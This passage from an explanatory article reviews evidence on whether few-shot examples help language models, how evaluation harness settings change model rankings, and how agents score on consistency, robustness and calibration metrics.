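With the corrected grading, Cheng and colleagues tested post-trained models of up to 72 billion parameters on GSM8K and the harder MATH dataset. They chose eight examples in seven ways, including at random and by the complexity of the solution. Accuracy was usually no higher than without examples. Solutions written by the stronger models Qwen2.5-Max and DeepSeek-R1 generally made better examples than the standard ones, but they rarely beat a prompt without examples. Weaker and older models, such as Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 2 7B, clearly benefited from examples.

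Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models tend to ignore the examples. In most settings, replacing half of the examples' tokens with "XXX" made little difference. Mathstral, in the other study, cannot have ignored the examples, because they lowered its score by ten points. The results may differ because Cheng and colleagues told the models in every prompt to reason step by step, which may have kept them closer to how they usually work.

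### Reasoning models and absurd football

When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it similarly recommended describing the problem and the desired output format without examples. It reported that few-shot prompting consistently lowered R1's performance.

In *Absurd World*, Albright, Muktadir and colleagues (2026) tested a later version of R1 and 13 other models from 2024 and 2025 on a much easier task. The model reads the commentary on a penalty shoot-out with five shots per team and names the winner. Some versions have strange rules: a miss scores a point, the lowest score wins, or the teams shoot the net at the ball. The prompt states the rules, so the model only has to count.

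Adding three solved examples to the prompt lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 81.8%. R1 answered 100% of questions correctly without examples and 92% with them. Nvidia's reasoning model Nemotron Ultra fell from 100% to 97%. Qwen2.5 72B was an exception, scoring about 98% either way.

The comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers took the few-shot questions from the half that models had done worst on without examples. But this can explain only part of the drop. Even if that half had contained every mistake models made without examples, their accuracy on it would have been about 89%, so about seven of the thirteen points must have another cause.

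The strange rules are not the main cause either, because accuracy fell by 11.8 points under the ordinary rules and by 14.6 under the strangest ones. Albright and colleagues suggest that the models were unfamiliar with this style of prompt, but they did not test that. If the example answers gave only the winner, they may also have encouraged some models to skip the counting.

### Where examples still help

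In mathematics and the football task, the question contains everything the model needs, but examples are more useful when the question leaves something out. If "foo" stands for negative reviews, for instance, the prompt has to show or state that. In de Wynter's tests on formal languages, where ordinary knowledge helped little, accuracy generally kept rising up to 50 or 100 examples.

The missing information can also be the standard by which someone will judge the answer. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 28 models on inferences that hold unless there is reason to think otherwise. From "birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird", one may infer that Tweety flies, but not after learning that Tweety is a penguin. The models answered yes or no, and the researchers compared their answers with expert judgements in the literature. These are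 some of the accuracies on the less controversial inferences:

| Model | No examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 51.2% | 79.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 50.8% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 78.2% | 94.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.0% | 96.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 96.5% | 89.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.9% | 76.6% |

Examples helped 22 of the 28 models, including all ten that scored below 60% without them. The prompts used the technical term "defeasibly infer", which the examples may have clarified. Models that already scored well had little to gain, and a few lost accuracy. The results for Opus and the small Llama show that both strong and weak models can do worse with examples.

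Results on specialist material are also mixed. In *Can Multimodal LLMs See Materials Clearly?*, Lai, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested models that accept images on questions from materials science. For 506 of these questions, the model had to classify microscope images, for instance by the structure of a titanium alloy or the type of defect. GPT-4o's accuracy on them rose from 52.2% without examples to 73.5% with 16, while human experts scored 88.9%. Solved examples can show directly what each category looks like under a microscope, which is hard to tell from its name. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also improved, but Gemini 1.5 Pro's results were inconsistent, and Qwen2.5-VL-32B got notably worse.

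All these comparisons used models from 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about the far more capable models of late 2026. A user with a few dozen labelled cases can check whether examples help a particular model by testing the prompt with and without them, using cases that are not in the prompt.

### How test settings change the ranking

Leaving out the examples does not make a test neutral. In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) gave 12 open post-trained models 3,679 multiple-choice questions without examples, using 26 settings of the harness, the software that turns each question into a prompt and each response into a score. In 24 settings, the model wrote its answer, with the options in one of six orders and the prompt in one of four formats. In the other two, the software chose the option with the highest likelihood per token, much as Brown and colleagues had done for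 most tasks with GPT-3.

Google's Gemma 4 31B scored between 31% and 89% on the same questions with the same weights, depending on the setting. It came first in 16 settings, Qwen3 14B in eight, and two other models in one each. Changing only the option labels from letters to digits moved first place from Gemma to Qwen, whatever the order of the options. In the two settings that used likelihood scoring, Gemma fell to ninth and tenth place. Mixtral 8x7B, which was eleventh in the standard setting, came first in one of these two, though by only three questions.

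The scoring method mattered most. On average, models got 60% of the questions right in all six option orders, 40% in all four formats, and 31% under all three scoring procedures (the standard one and the two based on likelihood). Parupudi did not separate wrong answers from unreadable ones, so some of these failures may be like those behind Qwen2.5's 3.0% score on GSM8K.

Parupudi also found that models next to each other in the ranking tied on the questions that both answered consistently, and argues that these questions therefore do not support the ranking. The ties follow partly from the definition of consistency. Such a question can favour one model only if that model gets it right in all 26 settings and the other gets it wrong in all 26, which will be rare for models of similar ability. The changes of winner are better evidence that the ranking depends on the harness.

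HELM tests every model under the same conditions, which prevents developers from choosing the settings that favour their own model. But the same settings may not suit every model equally well. Reporting results for several reasonable settings would show whether one model's lead over another depends on the settings chosen.

### Reliability without a few-shot test

Rabanser and colleagues measured reliability in agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. The agents received instructions and tools, and the tests did not depend on a set of solved examples for each task. The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web searches, files and calculations. From τ-bench, which simulates customer service, they used 26 airline tasks. They calculated twelve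 metrics in four groups:

| Group | What the metrics cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, types of action, order of actions and cost |
| Robustness | Accuracy after tool faults, changes in data format and rewordings of the task |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination and Brier score |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are |

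The metric for consistent outcomes shows how reliability can differ from accuracy. If an agent succeeds on a task in a fraction $p$ of its runs, its consistency on that task is $(2p-1)^2$. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest has a consistency of 1, and its users can learn which tasks to give it. An agent that solves each task in three out of five runs has the same accuracy but a consistency of 0.04.

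Accuracy on τ-bench and GAIA rose steadily over about two years of model releases. Overall reliability, the average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Consistency remained low even in the newest models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

To test robustness to wording, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each task in five ways that imitated hurried users, with typing errors, abbreviations and sentence fragments. The score is the accuracy on the rewritten tasks divided by the accuracy on the originals, with a maximum of 1. For example, an agent that drops from 80% to 68% scores 0.85. The models differed widely, and the newest ones generally showed only modest improvements. The sensitivity to wording that was marked in GPT-3 therefore persists in agents that work from instructions.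 The test used only 26 τ-bench tasks, so small differences between models on that benchmark mean little.

Most models scored close to the maximum when tools failed. Rabanser and colleagues find it surprising that agents cope with technical faults but not with rewordings. The fault test may have been too easy. According to the published pseudocode, the software starts a fault in 20% of tool calls, then makes up to three attempts to recover, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three attempts fail only 10.5% of the time, so an agent would see a fault in about 2% of its calls.

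For calibration, each agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing a task. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated than earlier ones, which were often overconfident, and Claude models did particularly well on both benchmarks. Higher accuracy may explain some of this, since it lowers an overconfident agent's calibration error even if the agent's confidence stays the same.

Errors in a benchmark also affect measured calibration. Rabanser and colleagues used 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier work had found mistakes in the other 24. The agents looked worse calibrated on the full set, since an agent that confidently gives the right answer appears overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

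Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. On open-ended tasks like GAIA's, a recent agent's average confidence therefore predicts its success rate better than before, but its confidence in individual answers is little better at showing which ones to check.
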